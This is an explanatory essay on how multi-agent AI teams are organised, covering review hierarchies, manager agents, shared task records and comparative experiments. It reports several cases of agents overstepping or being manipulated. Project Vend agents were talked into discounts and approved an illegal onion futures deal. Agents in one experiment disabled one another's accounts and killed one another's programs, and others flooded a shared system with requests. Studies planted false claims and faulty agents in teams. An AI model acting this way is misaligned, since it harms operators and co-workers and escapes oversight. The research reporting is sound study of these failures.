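A designer has to count the good work a manager rejects as well as the errors it lets through, because a manager that rejected everything would let no errors through. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compare two ways for fallible people to decide which projects to accept. In what they call a hierarchy, two reviewers work in series, and a project needs approval from both. In a polyarchy, they work in parallel, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other.

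If each reviewer passes a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The two arrangements treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

The table applies this to reviewers that each pass 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, and whose mistakes are independent.

| Approval needed | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted |
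|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two reviewers | 81% | 4% |
| All three of three reviewers | 73% | 0.8% |
| Either of two reviewers | 99% | 36% |
| One from each of two pairs | 98% | 13% |

With each extra level of required approval, managers reject more bad work but also more good work. If all three managers above a worker in the tree of 1,000 had to approve everything, they would together reject more than a quarter of the good work.

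The better arrangement depends on how much of the work is good and how much harm bad work does. If half of it is good, and the harm from accepting a bad piece equals the benefit from accepting a good one, these reviewers do better in series. If 95% is good, as with the ten workers, they do better in parallel unless the harm is more than about 11 times the benefit. Parallel review would also take less reading for those ten workers, because the second reviewer would read only the 13.5% of parts that the first rejected, instead of the 86.5% that the first accepted.

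These figures assume that reviewers are equally strict in both arrangements. When Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy became more lenient because each knew that the other would check the same project. This can change which arrangement does better. With equally strict reviewers, a smaller share of good projects favoured the hierarchy, but in one example where reviewers could adjust, the polyarchy made more profit when fewer than half of the projects were good. The reviewers in their model maximise profit, and a language model may not adjust in the same way. But a designer who tells a manager how strict to be should consider who else will check the work.

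The arrangement in the last row of the table passes more good work and less bad work than a single reviewer, but it takes up to four reviews. According to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), enough fallible decision-makers in the right arrangement can decide perfectly if their decisions are better than random, and only the cost prevents it. With agents, correlated decisions are a further obstacle. Two copies of a model that always agreed would pass 90% of good work and 20% of bad work in either arrangement, the same as one copy.

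Reports of successful review often leave out the good work that reviewers reject. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues use models from several providers so that the models' weaknesses differ. They cite a study by Naik of 78 difficult cases, in which requiring two models to agree on an answer raised precision from 73.1% to 93.9%, and requiring a third to agree raised it to 95.6%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so it doesn't count correct answers rejected because the models disagreed.

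In Sah and Stiglitz's model, rejected work is lost. A manager agent usually returns it to the worker instead, so a wrongful rejection leads to an unnecessary revision. This is less harmful than losing the work, if the revision doesn't make the work worse.

### Sending work back

Agachan and colleagues tested whether such revisions help. They had teams of five agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews from Amazon. A flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote one report per laptop, for 86 runs in total. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same models in the same roles. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject a worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per run. In the flat team, the manager could only comment on the work and pass it along.

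Five language models then scored every report from 1 to 5. The flat teams scored higher on utility (d = 0.42) and clarity of writing (d = 0.34), where d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both gaps were only about 0.09 points on the 1-to-5 scale. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer.

Revision seems to have caused the gap. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports in length, vocabulary and hedging. When the manager ordered a revision, the typical writer kept 88% of the text, softened its claims and added qualifications. The final reports were about as long as the flat teams' but contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". In the 11 runs where the manager sent nothing back, the reports were no worse than the flat teams'.

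Clarity also fell by 0.14 points with each revision the manager ordered. This is weaker evidence, because managers are more likely to send back poor drafts, and the drop halves without the three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision.

Some of the extra hedging may be accurate, since some laptops had only five reviews, and the researchers can't distinguish caution from evasion by counting hedging words. The judges were language models that may all prefer confident prose. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and disagreed. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 pairs, and the other in 7 of 19. The utility result stayed significant whichever model judge the researchers left out, but the clarity result did not.

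The manager also had few factual errors to catch on this task. In 85 of the 86 reports, the agents gave every specification in the listing correctly, so accuracy did not differ between the two kinds of team. A manager might do much better on a task where workers often make mistakes that it can detect.

The experiment is also a narrow test of flat against hierarchical teams. It compares compulsory revision with no revision, because the flat team's run ended after the critic's review and its writer never revised the report. A writer that could choose which comments to act on might have beaten both. Authority was not quite the only difference between the teams, because the hierarchical manager read all the work so far and the flat team's manager read only the latest output.

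Agachan and colleagues recommend ordering a revision only when a check fails, for example because a section is missing or the critic can't verify a claim. Their experiment didn't test this rule, but the results are consistent with it. A writer told that a figure is wrong can correct it, but one given a vague request for improvement can do little except soften what it has written.

### A chief executive for a shop

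Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a long trial of one agent supervising another in a real business. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, it worked alone and lost money, partly because staff talked it into giving discounts. For the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius had to report to Seymour Cash and ask it to approve financial decisions.

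Supervision reduced some of the obvious mistakes. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gave up only part of it. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, and requiring a second approval does little if the second agent approves almost 90% of requests.

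The manager agent also approved a contract to buy onions at a fixed price for delivery months later. Neither agent noticed a problem until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Some nights, the two agents drifted from business into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic later reduced these exchanges by changing the agents' instructions.

Anthropic attributes the poor supervision partly to both agents running on the same model, which gave them many of the same blind spots. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the second agent couldn't see many of the first one's errors. Both also tended to be too accommodating, which Anthropic suspects came from training the model to be helpful.

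The shop did start to make money in the second phase, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. Anthropic had also given Claudius newer models, better tools and new instructions, and staff had begun to tire of asking for deals. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering customers. An agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise helped more than the chief executive did, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

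Because so many things changed at once, the trial can't measure the effect of supervision alone. The models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, are also more than a year older than current ones, and newer models may be harder to talk into bad deals. Still, the trial illustrates how a supervisor can reduce the losses it monitors, such as discounts, while similar losses grow elsewhere.

### How a manager's error spreads

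A manager can also make mistakes of its own, and every agent below it may build on them. In the tree of 1,000 workers, a wrong order from a manager at the lowest level misleads ten workers, while one from the top can mislead all 1,000. If all 1,000 work on it for ten minutes each, they waste about 167 hours of work.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this spread by planting a false but plausible claim in one agent and counting how many agents then repeated or relied on it. In two frameworks that arrange agents in a star, a claim planted in the manager reached every agent. A claim planted in a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because the manager had to accept it before it could reach the other workers.

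They model the spread step by step. Let s be the probability that an agent holds the false claim. In each round, an agent that doesn't hold it can pick it up from any agent whose messages it reads, with probability β if that agent holds it. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. For agent i, this gives

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over the agents j that agent i reads. In the star, the best fit was β = 0.67 and δ = 0, so agents often accepted the claim and never dropped it. A worker that reads only a mistaken manager then has a 67% chance of holding the claim after one round, 89% after two and 96% after three.

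The model uses the same β in both directions, which doesn't fit the other result well. If managers accepted workers' claims 67% of the time, a claim planted in a worker would usually have reached the whole team. The low figures of 9.7% and 15.9% suggest that managers believed workers much less readily than workers believed managers.

Flat teams spread errors too. When few agents hold a false claim, it spreads if βr is greater than δ, where r depends on who reads whom. If every channel works in both directions, r is n − 1 for a mesh of n agents and √(n − 1) for a star. With ten agents, r is 9 for the mesh and 3 for the star, so the mesh amplifies a small error more at the same β. The measured β was lower in the mesh, at 0.37, but the claim still reached about 98% of the agents. In a star, the manager can stop a worker's error, but the manager's own error reaches every worker directly.

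Adding a reviewer didn't reliably stop the claim from spreading. In five of the six frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, it reached every agent, even though some of those teams included a reviewer or a quality checker. However, the researchers had written the claim into the first agent's standing instructions, so agents might question an ordinary mistake more often.

They also argue that late corrections are harder. Agents had produced one round of work based on the claim when it was corrected at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it was corrected at step 6. This count can only grow over time, so it measures how much work needs fixing, not whether agents resist the correction.

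A web page, document or customer can also deceive or compromise a manager, and the harm then spreads to every agent the manager directs. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested the Project Vend agents, its journalists staged a boardroom coup against the chief executive agent, according to an account in To Vima.

One defence is to check the manager's claims more carefully than the workers'. Xie and colleagues built software that splits messages into separate claims and blocks any that conflict with claims it has already confirmed. In one mode, it fully verified every uncertain claim, and the final result was free of the planted error in 94% of runs. In another, it fully verified only uncertain claims from agents with wide influence, such as those that combine others' work. The final result was then free of the error in 93% of runs, and the software used about half as many tokens per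 usable result. This mode saved almost no tokens in the star, probably because so many of the messages there come from the manager.

Blocking was essential. When the software could detect false claims but not block them or send them back, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection. The power to send work back did harm in the laptop experiment, but there the manager often had only an opinion about a report whose facts were already right, whereas this software rejected specific claims because of evidence against them.

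### Faulty workers and faulty managers

An earlier experiment seems to favour hierarchies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it introduced subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. They tested six systems on programming, maths, translation and judging text, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell least in hierarchies, more in flat teams and most in chains.

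This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' results because the faulty agent in the hierarchies was always a worker. In one hierarchy, an agent judged a debate between two others, one of which was faulty. Huang and colleagues attribute the small loss to the judge being able to compare the two debaters' answers.

Huang and colleagues also made a higher-level agent faulty in two of the other systems. In a programming team that works as a chain, the score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In a flat team of two, it was 29.3 with a faulty code writer and 25.3 with a faulty instruction giver. They found that the agent writing the code rarely recognised bad instructions, because its role was to follow them. A hierarchy can therefore contain a worker's errors better than any other structure and still be very vulnerable to its manager's errors.

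The ranking of the three structures is not very certain. Huang and colleagues tested only two systems for each structure, the systems also differed in their roles and instructions, and one of the flat teams had just two agents. The top-ranked structure's advantage may come from having several agents answer the same question, which a designer can arrange without a manager. In one of the chains, the researchers had agents question one another's work and added an inspector to correct their messages. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost because of the faulty agent.

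The ranking changes when the messages are faulty rather than the agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 tests in which they delayed, damaged or removed messages. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.2% for hierarchies and 3.3% for chains.

Nearly all of this advantage came from the last handoff, where one agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. When that message went missing, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others, because the evidence could still arrive by another path. When the fault affected an earlier request or observation, the structures differed by less than one percentage point. The final agent in this experiment's hierarchy depended on a single message, whereas the judge in Huang and colleagues' debate received two versions of the answer.

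An agent may make a decision without knowing that information is missing. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of failures showed no immediate sign of a problem, but this share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. The message still looked complete, so the agent checking it approved it. Giving the checking agent a second source for the evidence fixed some of these failures, but only when the same fault hadn't also damaged that source.

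## Coordinating through shared records instead of managers

Some of a manager's jobs don't need an agent. A shared record, such as a database, task list, code repository or forum, can keep track of who is doing what and pass one worker's results to another unchanged.

Each agent connects only to the shared record, so 1,000 agents need 1,000 connections. A mesh, in which every agent connects to every other, would need 499,500. A star, in which every agent connects to one central agent, needs equally few connections, but the central agent's context window fills up. A database has no context window, and it returns every entry exactly as the agent wrote it.

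The record reduces reading only if agents search it instead of reading all of it. If 1,000 agents each post a 500-token report and all read every report, the team reads almost 500 million tokens, as much as in the mesh. If each agent looks up only the nine reports it needs, the team reads 4.5 million. It doesn't matter which nine, as it does in the tree, because every entry in the record is equally easy to reach.

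But an agent can only search for what it knows it needs. If agent D records that the passenger counter on route 12 broke in June, agent E can find the warning but may have no reason to look for it. A manager that read both agents' work might notice that E needed it.

Agents also have to check the record for changes, which uses tokens even when nothing has changed. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) summarises a developers' event where one speaker said the software company Intercom had reportedly spent about 60% of its tokens on checking proposed code changes. Speakers recommended using ordinary code to watch for changes and wake the agent only when it has something to do.

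### Claiming a task

Suppose the team writing the bus report has a task list and no manager. B reads the list, sees that nobody has taken the fares chapter, and enters its own name. But C read the list a moment earlier and is doing the same. The second entry overwrites the first, and both agents write the chapter. To prevent this, the database has to check that the chapter is free and record the claim in a single step, in response to a request such as "enter B for fares if the space is empty". If B and C both send such a request, only the first succeeds, and the other agent has to pick another task.

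Agents built on the same model may clash more often than chance would suggest, because they tend to make the same choices. In one experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate copy of the code to work on) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If 30 agents all try to claim the same task, one succeeds and 29 fail. If those 29 then all try to claim the same next task, 28 fail, and so on, so the team makes 465 attempts to claim 30 tasks. It would need only 30 attempts if the database picked a free task for each agent.

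If B crashes, its name also stays next to the fares chapter, and nobody else takes it. The usual remedy is a lease, a claim that expires after, say, 30 minutes unless B renews it. If B is still running but slow to renew, C may start on the chapter while B is still writing, much as a standby manager can take over from one that is still working. The record then has to reject work submitted under the expired claim.

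Tasks can also stay open after somebody has finished them. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Meta that had some agents whose only job was to go through the open tasks and mark those that were already done.

### Locks and conflicts

A lock lets only one agent change something at a time. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, used locks to coordinate agents of equal rank. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. It needed the lock to change the file.

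Twenty agents slowed down to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. A lock has this effect if each task needs it for about 40% of the time the task takes, which limits total output to 1/0.4 = 2.5 times that of one agent, however many agents there are. Agents also held locks for too long, forgot to release them, or failed while holding them. Some changed the file without getting the lock first.

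Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control. Every agent can read the file freely, but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. If B and C both read version 12 and B saves first, the file becomes version 13. C's write then fails because it was based on version 12, so C has to read the file again and retry. No agent can block the others by forgetting to release a lock. Lin found this simpler and more reliable, though it didn't solve all of the team's problems.

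A retry takes little time if C only has to enter its name in a list, but much longer if it has to redo an hour's programming. Code repositories have this problem. An agent works on its own branch and then submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the main copy. In the Meta project, pull requests waited in a single queue. By the time one reached the front, it was sometimes incompatible with the main copy, so the agent had to fix it and queue again. Gloeckle and colleagues call the queue a "choke point". If testing each change takes five minutes, a queue that handles one at a time can accept at most 288 a day, however many agents the team has.

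Software that detects conflicting edits can also miss conflicting decisions. If B uses passenger counts from 2024 in one file and C uses counts from 2025 in another, both changes merge without a warning. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that agents writing code in parallel made implicit choices about style and unusual cases that often conflicted, which led to fragile products. In the designs that work at Cognition, another maker of programming agents, many agents contribute ideas, but changes to the code are made one at a time. This avoids conflicting changes but gives up much of the speed of a large team.

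### Marking dependencies

A task list can also record which tasks have to wait for others, so that software can offer an agent only the tasks whose prerequisites are complete. An agent will start too early if the agents leave out a dependency, or wait unnecessarily if they enter one that doesn't exist. If two tasks each depend on the other, neither ever becomes available.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most developed systems of this kind. Agents on the Prove2Me platform write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The platform stores each statement separately from its proofs. An agent that can't prove a statement outright can submit a proof-sketch, which proves it on the assumption that some simpler statements are true. Each simpler statement that nobody has proved yet becomes a new task. Once agents have proved them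 all, the platform marks the original statement as proved too.

Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so agents don't need locks and can rely on a statement staying the same. If a statement turns out to be false, an agent has to submit a corrected one. In one project, an agent based a proof-sketch on a statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent submitted a new version with the missing condition, which led to a complete proof. No manager had to decide which agent was right, because Lean could check the disproof.

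Several agents may still write the same statement in incompatible ways, so that nobody can combine their work. A statement may also differ slightly from what the mathematicians meant, and every proof that relies on it then inherits the error. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof fits its statement. To prevent both problems, the person who starts a project lists its main intermediate results, called milestones, and confirms that each one is stated correctly. This is a manager's job, but a human does most of it before the agents start.

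### When the record fails

A shared record is a single point of failure, like the manager at the center of a star, but it is usually more reliable. If a database is down 0.1% of the time and a manager 2% of the time, a 50-hour run loses three minutes with the database and an hour with the manager. A database is also easier to back up, because a second machine can hold an exact copy.

Agents can overload a shared system, however. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to keep asking, but together they made it very hard for any of them to get a job accepted. A limit on how often each agent could send requests would have prevented this.

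The Meta project had a similar problem with shared storage. When the researchers restarted the system, so many agents copied files at once that some copies and tests timed out. They fixed this by starting the agents at slightly different times.

Entries can also be out of date. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, gives an example from the agents' first proof of the theorem. One morning, their shared plan still estimated that a major part would take one to three more weeks. One agent had a much lower estimate that day, but the plan didn't reflect it until about 3:30 pm. The agents finished the part at about 9:40 that evening.

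### Forty-five agents and a forum

Anthropic also tested whether a shared forum helps agents find security flaws in software. It gave 45 agents the same instructions, a forum and 15 open-source projects to search. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

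| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The forum group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, and about three times as many per token. But the two groups didn't search the same code. The independent agents had to stay within each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws the forum group found were outside them. If we count only the flaws in core directories but all of the tokens, the forum group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

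Even this comparison doesn't isolate the forum's effect, because the forum group could also choose where to search and ran for much longer. A better test would give independent agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens. The forum may still have helped, since its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both groups' results, so anyone who wants to find as many flaws as possible should probably use both methods.

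This task also suits a forum because the agents don't depend on one another. If one misses a flaw, the others can carry on.

### Teams of 10 to 80 build a game

In Anthropic's next experiment, the agents' tasks depended much more on one another. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tested five Claude models and measured the share of the agents' pull requests that were merged into the main copy of the code.

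It also measured how much agents worked on the same files. An agent's code-sharing score is the average share of code in its files that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote more code. An agent scores zero if it works only on its own files, and close to one if it mostly makes small additions to other agents' files.

Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. The share of changes they merged fell steeply as teams grew. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and completed few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and merged most of their changes.

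A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence of teamwork. Agents can avoid conflicts by dividing the files among themselves, which is sensible if the parts of the game are nearly independent. If they aren't, the game may fail even though each part works.

Anthropic also tried three versions of the instructions. It told agents only to form teams in the first, listed the teams to form in the second, and in the third made one agent the "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference, and all the games were bad, running at the wrong speed for people and with baffling interfaces. This is some evidence that appointing a manager doesn't by itself produce coordination. It is weaker evidence that managers are useless, because when every team does badly, it's hard to tell much about which organisation is better.

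### What a forum can't fix

A forum only helps if agents post what they know and take one another's posts seriously. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. All four agents received a common set of facts that favored the worse option, while each decisive fact went to only one agent. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

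So the failure came from splitting the information between agents, not from the difficulty of the choice. Either agents didn't mention what only they knew, or they went along with the others once the others seemed to agree. A shared record would preserve a fact that only one agent knew, but only if that agent wrote it down.

Shared records also don't establish whose instructions take priority. In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each agent assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began disabling one another's accounts and shutting down one another's programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or not at all. Agents that made peace often did so through the shared record,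 leaving apologies and explanations in files or in the notes attached to code changes. A manager with authority over all three could have settled the matter at the start by choosing one language.

### Cursor brings back managers

Cursor found that agents with equal status avoided difficult tasks, even after it had replaced the locks. They made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for hard problems or for a whole feature. Work went on for long periods without progress.

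The company then divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start sub-planners for specific parts of the code. Workers pick up tasks, finish them and merge their changes without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. The new structure solved most of the problems, according to Lin. Hundreds of workers built a web browser of more than a million lines of code in close to a week, with few conflicts.

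With planners in place, the workers still picked up tasks and put their code in one repository, so they continued to coordinate through the shared record. The planners decided which work was worth doing, a choice no agent had been making in the flat team.

Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked the workers' changes for quality and resolved conflicts between them. Cursor removed the role because it created more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Unlike the planners, who also ranked above the workers, the integrator had to handle every worker's changes before they reached the main copy of the code.

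Lin's account is informative about how each design failed, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Cursor reports no measurements of the flat and hierarchical teams on the same project. It also put a lot of work into the agents' instructions, which Lin considers more important than the choice of model or design. Gloeckle and colleagues add that critics accused the browser project of relying heavily on existing open-source code.

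The Meta project, by contrast, began with a manager agent that divided a mathematical text into theorems and supervised a separate agent for each proof. This worked for short papers and single chapters, but context limits kept it from handling longer texts. The researchers replaced this arrangement with a shared repository, reviewers and a list of open tasks. About 30,000 agents then turned a textbook of more than 500 pages into 130,000 lines of Lean in a week, for about $100,000.

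Chen and colleagues compare this with a Prove2Me project in which six agents turned a different textbook into 151,000 lines in 13 days. The comparison doesn't show that Prove2Me is the better design, because the smaller team had newer models and many of the 30,000 agents did only one short job. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of Prove2Me from that of the models.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

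Teams of Claude agents have used shared records to write two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

The first team began without Prove2Me, a platform developed by researchers at Columbia University. Anthropic reports that the team's agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. These failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated lines.

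After the team moved to Prove2Me, dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days. They could look up which statements were ready to prove on the platform, so they no longer had to remember the state of the whole project. They could also search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement, but a second found a counterexample before anyone had built on it.

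A researcher occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, for example "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But no human wrote any of the mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal.

The platform didn't prevent all duplication. The proof has 29,511 theorems on the shared graph and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside individual proof files. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude estimated that about two in five theorem statements inside those files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Agents could find and reuse the results on the graph, but not the smaller lemmas in other agents' files.

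Prove2Me checks each proof separately. To confirm that the theorem was proved, Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as one project.

The second team had one lead and 999 helpers. Instead of Prove2Me, it had a general-purpose database and a shared code repository. Martin gives the main figures for both runs:

| | Published September 2026 | Published November 2026 |
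|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph of statements | Database and code repository |
| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | One lead agent |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

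The lead was told to split the problem into parts and assign them to the helpers, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead. Beyond that, the team had to organise itself. The database held instructions, tasks and notes, so the lead could reach 999 helpers without holding 999 conversations. The agents also used it to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. We can't tell from these instructions alone how much of the coordination came from the lead and how much from the database. A run with the same database and no lead would test this.

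The comparison doesn't show that the lead caused the ninefold increase in speed, because too much else changed. The second team had a newer model and many more agents. Its thousand agents worked for 28.7 hours, or 28,700 agent-hours, which is more than the first team used unless the first team had over 108 agents. The second team also started with 47 lemmas that the first had proved, the definitions it needed, a one-sentence sketch of the route and a list of 59 intermediate statements. The first team had to work out most of that for itself. Both teams also had a shared record, so the comparison can't establish whether a record works better than a manager.

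When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the team of 1,000, each agent had its own small virtual machine.

Both results may also be weak evidence about tasks such as the bus report. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so a helper can build on a lemma without trusting whoever proved it. No program can check in the same way whether a chapter on fares is fair or complete, so a plausible mistake in a shared record of such chapters would spread as easily as a correct result.

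### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

OpenAI used a still larger team of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow don't always have smooth solutions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, so humans did at least some of the managing. The agents took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write it in Lean, according to OpenAI figures repeated in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*.

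The 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each, compared with about 2 million each in the second Fermat run. We can't tell from those totals whether the agents had managers, a shared record or both. It is very unlikely that every agent kept in touch with every other, because that would have taken almost 50 million channels.

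## Which form of organisation works for which task

Cursor got further after adding managers, and Meta's textbook project got further after dropping one, but neither case was a controlled experiment. Researchers have since run fairer tests, which give the same task to the same model under several forms of organisation. The best form varies from task to task.

### Five organisations on six kinds of task

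In the largest comparison, Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one form of organisation and one benchmark (a standard set of tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually with three workers each. In the first kind, the agents worked without contact and software joined their outputs at the end. In the second, a flat team, the agents debated for three rounds. The third had a manager, and the fourth, a hybrid, had a manager plus some direct links between workers. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and instructions, and an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

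The table gives the single agent's score and how much higher or lower three of the teams scored, relative to it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Flat team | Team with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
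| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −6.5% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Averaged over all six tasks and all four kinds of team, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents. This average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Without financial analysis, teams would average about 15% below single agents, and without Minecraft, about 10% above them.

A gain also looks larger in relative terms when the single agent's score is low. In percentage points, the manager's gain on financial analysis (28) and its loss in Minecraft (29) are almost the same size.

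The agents' records suggest why the two tasks came out so differently. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A manager split the same job between one agent that researched the recipe, another that checked the inventory and a third that did the crafting. But looking up a recipe is quick and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. In financial analysis, one agent could read news about regulation, another could go through company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations, so the manager had three useful reports to combine.

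Complexity doesn't explain the difference. On Kim and colleagues' complexity scale from 0 to 1, financial analysis scores 0.407 and Minecraft 0.419.

### What the coordination cost

| Organisation | Average turns | Overhead | Error amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Flat team | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
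| Team with a manager | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Overhead here means extra turns, which leave fewer tokens for each turn when the total is fixed. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent has about 670 per turn, a team with a manager about 170 and a hybrid about 110.

The budgets were probably not fully equal. Kim and colleagues report that teams with a manager had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents. Since the two had almost the same success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that count. The researchers may have matched only the tokens used for reasoning, not those used for messages. If so, the comparison favours the teams, so their losses are stronger evidence than their gains.

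The error amplification figures estimate, from token use, how much extra work came from failures of coordination. The figure of 17.2 for independent agents does not mean that they made 17.2 times as many mistakes as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. By the averages in the table, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For teams with a manager, the ratio was 1.01.

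A manager therefore seems to prevent some failures, but far fewer than the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 suggests. The independent teams were also a weak baseline, because nobody compared the agents' outputs and any agent's mistake could end up in the final answer. Error amplification also didn't help predict team performance once the researchers accounted for the other measures of coordination.

### Is there a ceiling of three or four agents?

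Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, T, grew with the number of agents, n, roughly as

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724

Kim and colleagues predict that six agents would take 69 turns and ten would take 157. With a total of 4,800 tokens, ten agents would have about 31 tokens per turn, a sentence or two. The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for reasoning, and they call this a "hard resource ceiling".

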